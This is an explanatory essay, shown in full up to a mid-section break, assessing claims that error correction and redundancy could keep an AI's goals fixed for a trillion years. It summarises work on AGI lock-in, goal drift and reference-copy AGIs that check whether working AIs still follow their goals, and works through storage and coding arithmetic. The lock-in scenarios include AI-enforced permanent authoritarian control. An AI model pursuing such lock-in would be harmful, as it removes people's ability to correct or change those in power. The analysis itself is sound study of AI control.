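# Error correction, redundancy and the claim that an AI's goals could stay fixed for a trillion years

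## The argument and the terms needed to judge it

Some writers on the long-term future think that artificial intelligence could hold a set of goals fixed for far longer than the human species has existed. Their case starts from the fact that computers can copy digital data exactly and repair small errors in it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the fullest case in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that with AGI, people could preserve detailed specifications of many different goals without losing any information, and could build AI-run institutions that would pursue those goals for "at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years".

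The trillion-year claim is about the institution, which needs much more than good storage. For stored information alone, the paper calls errors extremely unlikely "even across millions or billions of years". To last a trillion years, the institution must also keep its AI systems faithful, leave the Earth before the Sun destroys it, and hold off every rival. The paper assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. It claims that all this is feasible, and only briefly discusses whether anyone would want to do it.

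### What lock-in is, and why software seems to allow it

Lock-in is a state in which some important feature of the long-term future, such as the values of those in power, has become very unlikely to change. *AGI and Lock-in* defines it as a drop in uncertainty: a feature's long-run outcome is in real doubt before it locks in, and afterwards only a much smaller set of outcomes has any serious probability. The paper considers but does not adopt an older definition from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, in which key aspects of the future become almost impossible to change, because that definition depends on who counts as able to change them. The philosopher William MacAskill illustrates the problem in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) with rulers who could revise their views at any time but never do. A definition based on impossibility excludes these rulers, although they are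 close to what most people worry about.

Many rulers have wanted permanence and failed to get it. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted twelve years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky gives several reasons for such failures. Rulers age and die, and new generations replace the populations they ruled. Governments see and control only a little of what their people do, climates and resources shift, and many governments would rather improve things than freeze them. Software weakens most of these causes of change. A program does not age, a copy can replace a lost original, and whoever runs the server can monitor everything on it. Karnofsky thinks attack by other societies is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove, and he describes his earlier coverage of lock-in as "pretty hand-wavy".

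### Bits, copies and rates of failure

A bit is the smallest unit of data, a 0 or a 1. A neural network's most important data are its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A computer stores each weight as a short string of bits. Today's networks have no separate file that lists their goals, so preserving those goals requires preserving the weights as a whole.

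Data can go wrong in two ways. An error is a stored or computed value that is wrong but not marked as wrong, as when a cosmic ray flips a 0 to a 1. An erasure is a loss whose location the operators know, such as a dead disk or a burned-out data center. Erasures are much easier to repair. If two of three copies of a file are lost, the operators can still recover the whole file from the third. But if two of the three copies hold the same wrong bit, a majority vote among them returns the wrong value.

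An error-correcting code adds redundant symbols to data so that a computer can reverse a limited number of errors or erasures exactly. The simplest code is repetition. Suppose that each copy of a bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong when the computer checks it, and that the copies fail independently. The majority of three copies is then wrong about 3 times in a million, and the majority of five about once in 100 million. Other codes are more efficient. The noisy-channel theorem, a basic result of information theory, implies that under certain assumptions a long enough message can have an arbitrarily small error probability with only a constant multiple of extra storage. Codes can still correct more erasures than errors. A code that doubles the length of the data can guarantee recovery when at most half of the symbols are missing, but only when at most about a quarter are wrong and unmarked.

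Error correction and redundancy don't work for long without maintenance, because rare bit flips accumulate until most copies of a bit are wrong. The repair interval is the time between one check-and-restore pass over the copies and the next. In the discussion under the forum version of the paper, *AGI and lock in*, Finnveden notes that no code helps once a magnetic drive has lost its magnetism. He therefore assumes hardware in regular use, which somebody services and replaces as it wears out. This requires a working civilization to supply electricity and spare parts.

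That makes the maintainers part of the system. The correction machinery is the hardware, software and agents that compare copies, decide which is right and restore the others. The reference copy is the version of the stored goals that the machinery uses to check and restore the other copies. If the reference copy is wrong, even a flawless repair copies the mistake to the others. A common-cause failure is one event or defect that damages many copies at once, such as a faulty update sent to every site. The figures above for three and five copies do not apply to such a failure because they assume that copies fail independently.

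The hazard rate is the probability of failure per unit of time, given survival so far. If it stays constant at *h* per year, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−*ht*). A hazard rate of one in a million per year gives a 37% chance of lasting a million years and practically no chance of lasting a trillion. The daily failure budget is the highest constant daily failure probability that keeps total risk below a chosen limit over the whole period. Real hazard rates need not be constant. *AGI and Lock-in* predicts that an institution will begin with enough stability to last a few decades and increase it as its knowledge and wealth grow.

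### How the argument developed

Living things copy their genes with occasional errors, and natural selection works on the resulting variation. Computers can compare redundant copies and apply error-correcting codes, which makes lasting mutations rarer by many orders of magnitude. By 2012 this contrast had entered debates about self-copying space probes. If each probe builds the next, selection might favor whatever spreads fastest and eliminate any other purpose the makers gave the probes, but near-exact copying leaves few mutations for selection to act on. The instructions for that purpose would also add little to the enormous store of data a probe already needs to navigate and manufacture.

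*AGI and Lock-in* uses the same contrast to argue that nothing like a biological virus would readily evolve among an institution's computers. It accepts that AI systems with different tasks and input histories would still vary somewhat. Error-correcting codes would not prevent this variation, because it does not come from copying errors.

In July 2021, *Value lock-in notes* moved the discussion from probes to goals in general. In these informal notes, Riedel (2021), a physicist then working at the funder Open Philanthropy, argued that once stable, goal-directed AGI exists, it will be technologically feasible for such an agent to fix its goals permanently, and set out the questions the claim depends on. Karnofsky cites the notes for the view that digital error correction could bring "quite extreme levels of stability".

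Two days after the date on the notes, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (Karnofsky, 2021) gave a concrete example of the idea. The essay's digital people are computer simulations of specific people, living in virtual environments and reacting to virtual events as the originals would. Its final section describes a community of them whose government turns authoritarian. The leader rewrites the environment's source code so that certain facts, such as who holds power, can never change. Whenever one of these facts is about to change, the environment blocks the action or resets itself to an earlier state. Outsiders could still hack or destroy the server, but by then it might be light-years from anyone who wanted to. Karnofsky adds that a decent society could use the same method to keep dictators out.

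In coding theory, error correction reverses accidental changes to symbols, and the mathematics defines what counts as a change. Karnofsky uses the phrase more broadly, for keeping copies that can roll back anything that changes "for any reason", including changes the inhabitants made on purpose. That kind of rollback needs a rule for which changes count as errors, or an agent to decide, and coding theory provides neither.

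*AGI and Lock-in* developed the idea into a step-by-step argument. Finnveden was the lead author, parts of the text began as an unfinished report by Riedel, and Shulman contributed many of the ideas. Forethought, the research organization that hosts the paper, dates it to October 2022, but the web edition gives a release date a year later. The argument about storage appears in three short passages.

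The opening passage deals with what to store. The people who wrote the Bible influenced later ages, but they did not record enough detail to settle every dilemma that new technology has created, and nobody can now ask them. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be a whole-brain emulation (a human brain run as software) or a new AI that had spent a long time learning from the institution's founders how they wanted edge cases decided. The claim excludes some values, such as those that object to being locked in.

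The paper then turns to digital error correction. For storage and communication, it describes majority votes and more efficient codes. For computation, it proposes breaking the work into parts, running each part on several pieces of hardware, and passing on the most common output. When asked for a figure in the forum discussion, Finnveden estimated how much redundancy would keep a petabyte intact for a billion years. The next section examines that calculation in detail.

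Larger accidents, which ruin many bits at once, are usually rare. According to the paper, they should also be noticeable, because someone sees an earthquake, for example, or because the system breaks down immediately. An institution can therefore keep copies in many distant places and replace each one it loses. Only simultaneous destruction across the world would remove them all. The paper therefore concludes that institutions can easily reach a level of stability that "can only be interrupted by worldwide catastrophes or intelligent action".

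MacAskill's 2025 version adds a use for the stored copy while the institution is running. *Persistent Path-Dependence* imagines a single dominant power that wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. It aligns an AGI, which here means giving it the goal of enforcing the constitution, and provides the means to do so. For example, it could let the AGI run the country, or build every military and police robot to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when in doubt. The power then stores copies of the AGI's weights in several locations, so that losing any one does no harm. The AIs that do the daily work will learn and update their weights over time, and may change in the process. The institution therefore periodically reloads the original AGI to check whether they still adhere to their original goals.

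MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, his summary of the paper, adds that their views would be decisive. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, provided each could verify what the other's AI systems were built to do.

The frozen original is a reference copy that has to do more than a backup disk. A small program can check whether two files match by comparing them bit by bit, but the reloaded AGI has to judge whether a successor with different weights, in a world the original has never seen, still serves the constitution. Storage guarantees that the same AGI makes this judgment each time, but not that it judges well, and any flaw in the original comes back with every reload.

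### The argument in numbered steps

Put together, the versions share a common skeleton.

1. People can store an AI's goals as data, in enough detail to settle cases that nobody foresaw.
2. Codes, redundancy and regular repair can correct small errors in storage, communication and computation.
3. Copies in distant places allow the data to survive any local disaster.
4. So only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action can interrupt the storage.
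5. A system restored from intact data still pursues the same goal.

If all five steps hold, the goal lasts as long as the storage does. Steps 2, 3 and 4 concern data, and step 5 concerns conduct, meaning what the system does when it runs. Step 1 concerns both. Saving a file of weights involves only data, but whether the file amounts to a goal that settles unforeseen cases depends on how the system would act in them.

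The paper states that its methods for the data steps need discrete numbers, because a code can restore a 0 or a 1 exactly, but a continuous scale has no such fixed points to return to. This assumption seems safe, since almost all AI systems run on discrete numbers, and discrete computation can simulate continuous computation to any desired precision. The methods also assume some independence between errors. The authors think this is reasonable for small hardware faults but say it fails for larger interference. If a meteor hits a computer, no arrangement of the data inside will save it, so they propose keeping copies far apart.

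A fault could also be widespread yet go unnoticed, a case between the small unmarked error and the large visible accident. For example, a defect in the software that restores the copies could write the same wrong value at every site without setting off an alarm. The paper says that large events "tend to be noticeable", especially in a system built to flag suspicious ones, but a tendency allows exceptions, and a trillion years gives them many chances to occur. The paper's exception for intelligent action is also broad, since it covers both enemies and the institution's own maintainers, who have access to every copy.

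*AGI and Lock-in* is more careful about an AI's conduct than many of the people who repeat its argument. It states that digital error correction guarantees correct storage and execution, but "does not protect against unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data". An AI that acts in the world has to learn, and learning changes it even when every bit is correct. The paper treats this as a separate problem called goal drift, which is a gradual or sudden change in what a system pursues, including change caused by learning. It discusses drift in a separate section, proposes different remedies for it, and expresses less confidence about it than about storage.

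A behavioral error, an action that departs from the intended goal, can therefore occur without any corrupted bits. The system may have drifted, or it may be identical to the original but face a situation in which the original would also have acted badly. Conversely, a flipped bit in a weight may have no observable effect.

Finnveden describes the case in which the two kinds of step would come together. If an AI kept its goals separate from the rest of its thinking, in what the forum discussion calls a values-file, it could learn without altering them, and storing the file with enough redundancy would straightforwardly preserve them. Human values seem instead to be a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, and Finnveden and coauthors leave open whether AGI will resemble humans in this.

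Restatements tend to lose this condition. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in risks, breaks the claim into digital storage of complex values, error correction, and distributed copies, all of which concern data. From these it concludes that a digital entity in charge of some domain can preserve its *control* "in its exact state without error in perpetuity", which is also a claim about conduct and the outside world.

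The boldest versions of the claim appear in online comment threads. One argument holds that a strong enough code, with very little overhead, would probably allow no errors before the end of the universe. Some people go further and put the chance of an error at absolutely zero. The chance is never zero, because random faults can always exceed what a finite code can correct, but "probably" is much easier to defend for accidental, independent errors in a well-maintained archive. A comment quoted in the discussion of *The control problem*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, applies the argument to AI systems. It claims that an aligned AI could design a sturdier successor with enough error-correcting codes that its instances would be corrupted approximately zero times before the heat death of the universe. The reply was that this gives error correction a "magical quality" across levels of abstraction.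 Codes protect symbols, but the commenter wanted a guarantee about what a whole system would do to the planet. The reply leaves open whether a successor could stay aligned for some other reason, such as a design whose goals learning cannot change, but that would need evidence beyond the reliability of the storage.

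## Calculating how many copies a trillion years requires

A trillion years is about 3.65 × 10¹⁴ days. Suppose an institution's founders will accept a 1% chance of losing its stored goal at some point in that time. If the risk is the same every day, the highest daily risk they can accept is 1% divided by the number of days, which is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁷, or 1 chance in 36 quadrillion. For a billion years, the daily limit is a thousand times higher, at 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

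No ordinary storage device comes close to this on its own. In *Bit Preservation*, Rosenthal (2010) considered a far easier target, a 50% chance of keeping a petabyte (a million gigabytes, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits) undamaged for a century. If each bit flips at random and independently of the others, this requires a "bit half-life" (the time after which a bit has a 50% chance of having flipped) of 8 × 10¹⁷ years, about 60 million times the age of the universe. Computer memory with the error rate that Finnveden uses below has a bit half-life of roughly 127 million years, which is too short by a factor of six billion.

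Redundancy has to close that gap, and relatively few copies are enough if they fail independently. But real losses often come in clusters, which can make the risk far higher.

### Majority votes with daily repair

*AGI and Lock-in* contains no long-term storage calculation, but links to Finnveden's answer in the forum discussion. A reader had objected that with any fixed amount of redundancy, an error becomes likely given enough time, and asked how much larger a petabyte of data would have to become for the chance of an error over a billion years to fall below 1%.

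Finnveden assumed that each stored bit has a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping per day. The figure comes from a reported error rate for RAM, a computer's working memory, which is probably less stable than hardware built for long storage. At that rate, about 120,000 bits would flip each day in a single copy of a petabyte. In the proposed scheme, the computer stores each bit *N* times and uses the majority value when reading it. Once a day, it resets all *N* copies to the majority value.

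The daily reset matters as much as the copies, because it keeps flips from accumulating. A bit is lost only if most of its copies flip within the same day.

Suppose *p* is the chance that one copy flips in a day. With three copies, the majority is wrong if two flip, and there are three possible pairs, so the daily chance of losing the bit is about 3*p*². With five copies, three must flip, which can happen in ten ways, so the chance is about 10*p*³. With seven it is about 35*p*⁴. Multiplying the daily chance by the number of bits and the number of days gives the expected number of losses. When that number is small, it nearly equals the probability of at least one loss.

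With one copy, a given bit has a 0.4% chance of surviving a billion years without a flip. Three copies reduce the risk of error to about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per bit, so about two million of the petabyte's 8 × 10¹⁵ bits would end up wrong (Finnveden gives the figure as a million). With five copies, the whole petabyte has about a 99.99% chance of surviving a billion years without an error.

Finnveden stopped at a billion years. The trillion-year column below is new arithmetic, using the same formula and the same flip rate.

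| Copies of each bit | Chance per day of an error somewhere in the petabyte | Over a billion years | Over a trillion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically certain | almost every bit flips at least once | every bit flips many times |
| 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | about 2 million errors | about 2 billion errors |
| 5 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 99.99% chance of no error | 91% chance of no error |
| 7 | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁶ | error chance about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | error chance about 5 × 10⁻¹² |

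With five copies, the risk is ten times the trillion-year budget, and with seven it is far below the budget. In this model, lasting a trillion years is not much harder than lasting a billion, because the longer period multiplies the risk by a thousand and adding two copies divides it by about 19 billion.

The result depends heavily on the repair interval. For *N* = 2*m* + 1 copies, total risk over a fixed period grows as the *m*-th power of the interval. If the computer repaired five copies monthly instead of daily, the risk over a billion years would rise about 900-fold, from 0.01% to almost 9%. If it repaired them every hour, the risk over a trillion years would be less than 0.02%. Finnveden chose one day only as a rough figure, and warned that very frequent resets could interfere with normal use and that errors in the resetting itself might start to dominate. With seven copies, a computer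 could make repairs once a year and still have only about a 0.03% chance of an error in a trillion years.

A higher flip rate has a similar effect. If bits flipped ten times as often, the risk would rise a thousandfold with five copies and ten-thousandfold with seven. Seven copies would still easily meet the budget, with a total risk of about 5 × 10⁻⁸.

File size matters much less, because risk rises only in proportion to it. A neural network with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up two terabytes, one five-hundredth of a petabyte. For a file of that size, five copies with daily repair give a 99.98% chance of no error in a trillion years.

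### Codes that do more with less storage

Repetition wastes a lot of storage. Coding theorists compare it with other codes using the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings of equal length differ. The strings 10110 and 10011 have a Hamming distance of 2 because they differ in the third and fifth positions. A code allows only certain strings, called codewords, and the distance *d* of the code is the smallest Hamming distance between any two of them. If *d* is large, many positions in a codeword have to change before it is closer to a different codeword.

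A code of distance *d* can correct *t* errors and *e* erasures together whenever 2*t* + *e* < *d*. Outside the *e* erased positions, any two codewords still differ in at least *d* − *e* places. The damaged string differs from the original in *t* of these places, so it differs from every other codeword in at least *d* − *e* − *t*. The original is therefore the closest match when *t* < *d* − *e* − *t*, which rearranges to 2*t* + *e* < *d*.

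Under this rule, one unmarked error counts as much as two erasures, which are known losses. Five copies of a bit form a code of distance 5, which can correct two errors, four erasures, or one error and two erasures.

Reed–Solomon codes, which Irving Reed and Gustave Solomon introduced in 1960, achieve a large distance with little extra storage. CDs, DVDs and QR codes use them. The encoder treats a block of *k* symbols as the coefficients of a polynomial of degree less than *k*. It evaluates the polynomial at *n* different points, using a finite number system in which the arithmetic is exact, and stores the *n* results. Two different polynomials of degree less than *k* can agree at no more than *k* − 1 points, so their stored values differ in at least *n* − *k* + 1 places. This minimum is the code's distance, and no code with the same *n* and *k* has a larger one.

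A standard version has *n* = 255 and *k* = 223, with one byte (eight bits) per symbol. Each block holds 223 bytes of data and 32 bytes of redundancy, which adds only about 14% to the size of the file. The code's distance is 33, so it can correct any 16 wrong bytes in a block, or any 32 missing ones.

Finnveden did not calculate what such a code would achieve, but the result can be estimated from the same assumptions. A byte has eight bits, so its chance of going wrong in a day is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. A block becomes unrecoverable only if at least 17 of its 255 bytes go wrong before the next repair. There are about 1.3 × 10²⁶ ways to choose 17 bytes out of 255, and the chance that a given 17 all fail is (1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰)¹⁷, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶⁹. The chance of losing a block is therefore roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁴³ per day. A petabyte fills about 4.5 × 10¹² blocks, so the chance of losing any of them over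 a trillion years, or 3.65 × 10¹⁴ days, is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹⁶.

Such a small number probably means nothing outside the model, but it does show that, within the model, random flips require little redundancy. A Reed–Solomon code with six redundant bytes per 255-byte block can correct three wrong bytes. With daily repair, it would preserve a petabyte for a trillion years with about a 0.005% risk of data loss. It needs 2.4% extra storage, compared with 600% for seven copies.

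### What Shannon's theorem guarantees

Claude Shannon's noisy-channel theorem of 1948 sets the limit on how efficient such codes can be. A channel is anything that carries symbols and sometimes garbles them. Storage is a channel in which writing is sending and reading is receiving. For each level of noise, a channel has a capacity, the largest share of the stored symbols that can carry data rather than redundancy. Shannon proved that for any share below capacity, there are codes that make the probability of error as small as one likes, if the blocks are long enough.

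For a channel that flips each bit independently with probability *p*, the capacity is 1 − *H*(*p*), where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). At Finnveden's daily flip rate, *H*(*p*) is about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so protecting a petabyte against one day's flips takes, in principle, a little more than half a megabyte of redundancy. A real code needs more than this minimum, but the minimum is small enough to explain why *AGI and Lock-in* can describe the extra storage as a small constant factor.

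The theorem does not guarantee an error probability of zero, and with daily repair, a code with a fixed block length has a new chance to fail on each of 3.65 × 10¹⁴ days. The forum reader's objection is therefore correct for any fixed code. But the institution can cover a longer period without increasing the proportion of redundancy. At rates below capacity, the error probability of a good code falls exponentially with block length, so the institution can use longer blocks, whose length has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of days.

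Capacity also depends on how long the data go without repair, and the small constant factor applies to data that somebody keeps repairing. If nobody repaired Finnveden's memory for a billion years and its bits kept flipping back and forth at the same rate, each bit would end up almost as likely to be wrong as right. The capacity would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so each bit of data would need at least 4.5 billion stored bits. After a trillion years, practically no capacity would be left.

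The theorem also assumes that the noise follows the stated statistics. A capacity calculated from random flips doesn't account for a power surge that damages a whole rack of machines. Another assumption is that the encoder and decoder make no mistakes, but real voting circuits fail too. Finally, the theorem proves that good codes exist but doesn't show how to build them, although engineers have since built codes that come close to the limit.

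### Losing whole sites

To guard against the loss of a whole building, Finnveden added a second layer of complete copies at different places on Earth. The calculation uses a 0.1% chance of losing each site on any given day, or about once every three years, whether to an earthquake that shatters the hardware or to an accidental deletion. Finnveden thinks this rate is too pessimistic for a careful operator. Finnveden also assumes that somebody notices each loss at once and replaces the copy within a day.

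A lost site is an erasure, so one surviving site is enough to restore all the others. The probability of losing all five sites on any given day is 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. Over a billion years, there is a 99.96% chance that this never happens.

Extending Finnveden's arithmetic again, the same five sites have only about a 69% chance of survival over a trillion years. Their daily risk is about 36 times what the 1% budget allows. A sixth site reduces the risk a thousandfold and raises the chance of survival to 99.96%.

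Replacing a data center within a day seems optimistic, and the number of sites needed depends strongly on this assumption. Suppose replacement takes a month. A rough model divides time into months and gives each site a 3% chance of being lost in each one. Six sites would then almost certainly all fail in the same month at some point in a trillion years, and the institution would need ten to keep the total risk below 1%. A power that controls most of the world's economy could easily add four sites, but an operator who takes years to notice or replace a loss would need many more.

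Instead of keeping complete copies, an operator could treat each site as one symbol of a Reed–Solomon code and spread the data over 20 sites so that any ten can reconstruct everything. At the original failure rate of 0.1% a day, with replacement within a day, the data are lost only if at least 11 sites fail on the same day. The chance of that happening over a trillion years is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. The scheme needs twice the storage of a single copy, compared with six times for six complete copies. However, a disaster that leaves only nine of the 20 coded sites standing destroys the file, whereas six complete copies can survive the loss of all but one site.

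### How fast the number of copies must grow

A trillion years is an arbitrary stopping point, and any fixed number of copies will eventually fail. If the chance of losing all the copies is the same every day, however small, the probability of survival shrinks toward zero over time. In *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) asked how quickly the number of copies would have to grow to prevent this. They considered both stored information and people who want to live forever, and the same mathematics applies to both.

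Let µ be the probability that one copy disappears in a unit of time, and *N*(*t*) the number of copies at time *t*. The copies fail independently, and a surviving copy quickly replaces any that are lost. All of them disappear at time *t* with probability µ^*N*(*t*), so the probability of surviving forever is an infinite product:

*P* = (1 − µ^*N*(1)) × (1 − µ^*N*(2)) × (1 − µ^*N*(3)) × …

By a standard result, such a product is greater than zero when the sum µ^*N*(1) + µ^*N*(2) + µ^*N*(3) + … is finite. If the number of copies stops growing, the sum is infinite and *P* is zero. If *N*(*t*) = *t*, the owner adds one copy per unit of time and the sum is a geometric series with a finite total, so *P* is greater than zero.

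Far slower growth is enough. Suppose the number of copies grows as the logarithm of time, *N*(*t*) = logₐ *t*. Then µ^(logₐ *t*) equals 1/*t*^*b*, where *b* = ln(1/µ) / ln *a*. The sum of 1/*t*^*b* over all *t* is finite whenever *b* is greater than 1, which requires *a* to be less than 1/µ. The base must also be greater than 1 for the logarithm to grow, so the full condition is 1 < *a* < 1/µ. Rounding the logarithm down to a whole number of copies does not change the result. Sandberg and Armstrong also show that the required rate of copying stays bounded.

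In Finnveden's example µ is 0.001, so the institution has to add one site each time its age grows by some fixed factor smaller than 1,000. With a factor of 100, it keeps five sites for the first billion years, six until it is 100 billion years old, seven until it is 10 trillion, and so on. The first stage carries about a 0.04% risk of failure, and each later stage carries about a tenth of the previous stage's risk. Even over infinitely many stages, the total risk is only about 0.04%. With a factor of exactly 1,000, every stage would carry the same risk, and the institution would eventually fail, though after a very long time.

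Sandberg and Armstrong also let the risk to each copy change over time. If it falls in proportion to 1/*t*, the original and a single backup are enough for a nonzero chance of lasting forever. If it falls faster, no backup is necessary. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could gradually become more stable as it invested more and learned from experience. If this reduced the risk to each copy quickly enough, the institution would need fewer copies than a constant hazard rate implies.

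The theorem is weaker than the paper's title might suggest, because it guarantees only a nonzero chance of survival, which can be small. The proof also assumes that the copies are independent, and Sandberg and Armstrong call achieving this "in practice a very hard problem". Because nothing travels faster than light, the number of copies can grow no faster than the volume of an expanding sphere. That limit is far above the logarithmic growth the theorem requires, but the expansion of the universe will eventually put distant galaxies out of reach as raw material. Later still, matter that can store information may itself become unstable, and extra copies would not help.

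### What the redundancy costs

Finnveden's complete scheme keeps five copies of each bit at each of five sites, so it needs 25 times as much storage as the original file. The forum reader who asked for the estimate pointed out that an institution protecting all its data this way would use 96% of its storage for redundancy, and asked whether that would weaken it against less careful rivals.

Finnveden replied that it depends on how much data needs this protection. Storing every bit 25 times would be a serious handicap, but storing "a few crucial files" that way, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would take little extra storage. That seems right for the file that holds the goal. The trillion-year version, with seven copies of each bit at each of six sites, needs 42 times the original storage, or 84 terabytes for the two-terabyte network described above. Using the standard Reed–Solomon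 code at each site instead would take about 14 terabytes.

The second part of the reply is more speculative. Besides slowly corrupting an institution's values, random errors might split it into quarreling factions that a united enemy could easily conquer, much as cancer harms an animal. Any institution would then have a reason to suppress errors, even if it didn't care about keeping its values fixed.

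The same reader also asked whether a power with no rivals might accept some risk of change in return for ten times the usable storage. Finnveden answered that such a power would be extremely rich in any case. If its goals were easy to satisfy, it would have enough resources to guard against even unlikely disasters. If it always wanted more, most of the resources it wanted would be far away in space and time, so it would have strong reasons to prevent its values from changing. Finnveden allowed an exception for values that put less weight on the future simply because it is later. An institution with such values might decide that the last few copies were not worth the storage they took up.

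An archive needs bandwidth as well as storage space. To repair five copies of a petabyte every day, each site must read five petabytes a day, or about 58 gigabytes a second. The standard Reed–Solomon code reduces this to about 13 gigabytes a second. Rosenthal points out that checks tend to become rarer as an archive grows, because each one takes longer and costs more. Its owners can also usually afford fewer copies as each copy gets bigger. Neither problem is serious for a file of a few terabytes, but an institution preserving all its records along with its goal would face both.

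### Storage that nobody maintains

All of these schemes assume that someone will keep supplying power and replacing worn-out machines. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct-Readout Optical Archival Storage in Fused Silica Using QR Microstructures*, put the working life of hard disks and solid-state drives at no more than several decades, after which the owner has to move the data to new devices. Magnetic tape also needs regular renewal. Some engineers have therefore tried to make a storage medium that lasts without maintenance.

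A stored bit is a physical state separated from other states by an energy barrier. Random thermal motion occasionally carries the system over the barrier, and the bit is lost. The average time before this happens grows exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by *kT*, the typical energy of thermal motion at temperature *T*.

*Towards Gigayear Storage Using a Silicon-Nitride/Tungsten Based Medium* (de Vries, Schellenberg and colleagues, 2013) uses this relation to calculate how high the barrier has to be. It allows one bit in 100,000 to go wrong, since codes can comfortably correct that many, and assumes a billion attempts to cross the barrier per second. A million years requires a barrier of 63 *kT* and a billion years 70 *kT*, both well within reach of current technology. The same formula gives 77 *kT* for a trillion years. The height of the barrier, like the number of sites,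 needs to grow only with the logarithm of time.

To test whether data could last a million years, researchers heat a sample to speed up its decay, then extrapolate to room temperature. De Vries and colleagues tested tungsten lines sealed in silicon nitride, a hard ceramic. By their model, an hour at 445 kelvin (172 °C) without damage would indicate that the sample could last a million years at room temperature. The sample showed no visible damage after about an hour at 473 kelvin, or in further tests at up to 848 kelvin. Four hours at 1,373 kelvin, a temperature that a hot spot in a house fire can reach, destroyed it. In a second sample, which held QR codes, the top layer cracked as the temperature rose and fewer codes remained readable, although the tungsten underneath was still there.

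These tests are encouraging but indirect. The researchers inspected the lines under an electron microscope but did not measure an error rate. Their model also assumes that one jump over a single barrier destroys a bit, whereas in some materials a bit can decay through a series of smaller steps. They note that heating a sample does not test the risk of theft, meteor impact or the Sun's growth into a red giant.

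The longest estimate is for glass. In *Eternal 5D data storage via ultrafast laser writing in glass*, Kazansky, Cerkauskaite and colleagues (2016) used very short laser pulses to write tiny layered structures into fused quartz. They measured how these structures decayed at 900 to 1,100 °C and extrapolated to a decay time of 3 × 10²⁰ years at 30 °C, give or take a factor of ten. This is about 300 million times as long as a trillion years. But the extrapolation spans almost 900 degrees and is valid only if the same process controls decay over the whole range. A different process that is too slow to notice in a short test could still matter over a trillion years at room temperature.

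More recent work has focused on making glass storage practical, and its lifetime estimates are more modest. Microsoft Research's *Project Silica’s advances in glass storage technology* reports that the company can now write data into borosilicate glass, the material used in oven doors, and that the data should last at least 10,000 years. Nature Asia's *Glass offers a clear method for long-term data storage* (2026) reports that this estimate is for storage at 290 °C, so the data would probably last longer at room temperature. The estimate doesn't account for mechanical stress or chemical corrosion.

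The system can store 4.84 terabytes on one plate, so a petabyte would need about 207 plates. At the reported writing speed of 65.9 megabits a second, a single machine would take almost four years to fill them. Project Silica (2026) told the Library of Congress in March that the research was complete and that the laser was the only remaining obstacle to a commercial product. The etched-silica discs of Li and colleagues are easier to read because they need only an ordinary microscope, and they use Reed–Solomon codes to correct errors caused by damage. But each disc holds only an estimated 2.85 gigabytes, so a petabyte would need about 350,000 discs.

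An unattended archive and a maintained one depend on opposite assumptions about the future. De Vries and colleagues think a controlled environment has only a slim chance of running for a million years, so they want a medium that doesn't need one. Finnveden assumes a civilization that will keep its machines running, because the institution needs them anyway. Finnveden's assumption is hard to avoid when preserving an AI's goals. A glass plate can preserve weights, but nothing acts on them until somebody reads the plate and loads them into a working computer. The plate also can't replace itself if someone breaks it.

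Durable media could still make maintenance easier. Rosenthal warns that moving data to new machines does not reduce the total time the bits are at risk, and that the move itself may introduce errors. An institution that moved its data every five years would do so 200 billion times in a trillion years. To keep the total risk from these moves below 1%, the chance of an uncorrected error in each would have to be less than about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. If it kept the data on glass and rewrote the plates every 5,000 years, it would need only 200 million moves, and the chance of an uncorrected error in each could be a thousand times higher.

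## Repairing data with hardware that also fails

The storage calculation leaves out mistakes by the circuits that count the votes and rewrite the copies. The damage these mistakes do depends on how the designer arranges the circuits.

If one circuit counts the votes for a bit and writes the result to all seven copies, a single mistake makes all seven wrong, and no later vote can recover the bit. Repairing a petabyte daily for a trillion years takes about 3 × 10³⁰ of these votes, so keeping the total risk below 1% would require an error rate below about 3 × 10⁻³³ per vote. If each copy instead has its own voting circuit, which reads all seven copies but rewrites only its own, a mistake damages one copy and the next day's vote repairs it. If each circuit makes mistakes as often as a stored bit flips, the daily error rate per copy doubles. With seven copies, the risk over a trillion years then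 rises by a factor of 2⁴, or 16, from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 8 × 10⁻¹¹, which is still far below 1%.

The mathematician John von Neumann extended this idea from storage to computation. In lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956, he examined how to build a reliable machine when every component sometimes fails.

### Von Neumann's threshold

Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, began with a component that takes three inputs and outputs whichever value the majority of them have. The component itself gives the wrong output with probability ε. Suppose that the three inputs should all be the same, and that each is independently wrong with probability η. The chance that at least two are wrong is 3η² − 2η³. The output is wrong if the inputs mislead a working component, or if the component fails when the majority is right, so its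 error probability is

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

The designer can feed these outputs into more layers of voting. With ε at 1%, an initial error rate of 20% falls to 11%, then 4.4%, then 1.6%, and settles just above 1%. With ε at 20%, even an initial error rate of 1% rises to 20%, then 26%, then 30%, and approaches 50%, where the output is no better than a coin toss.

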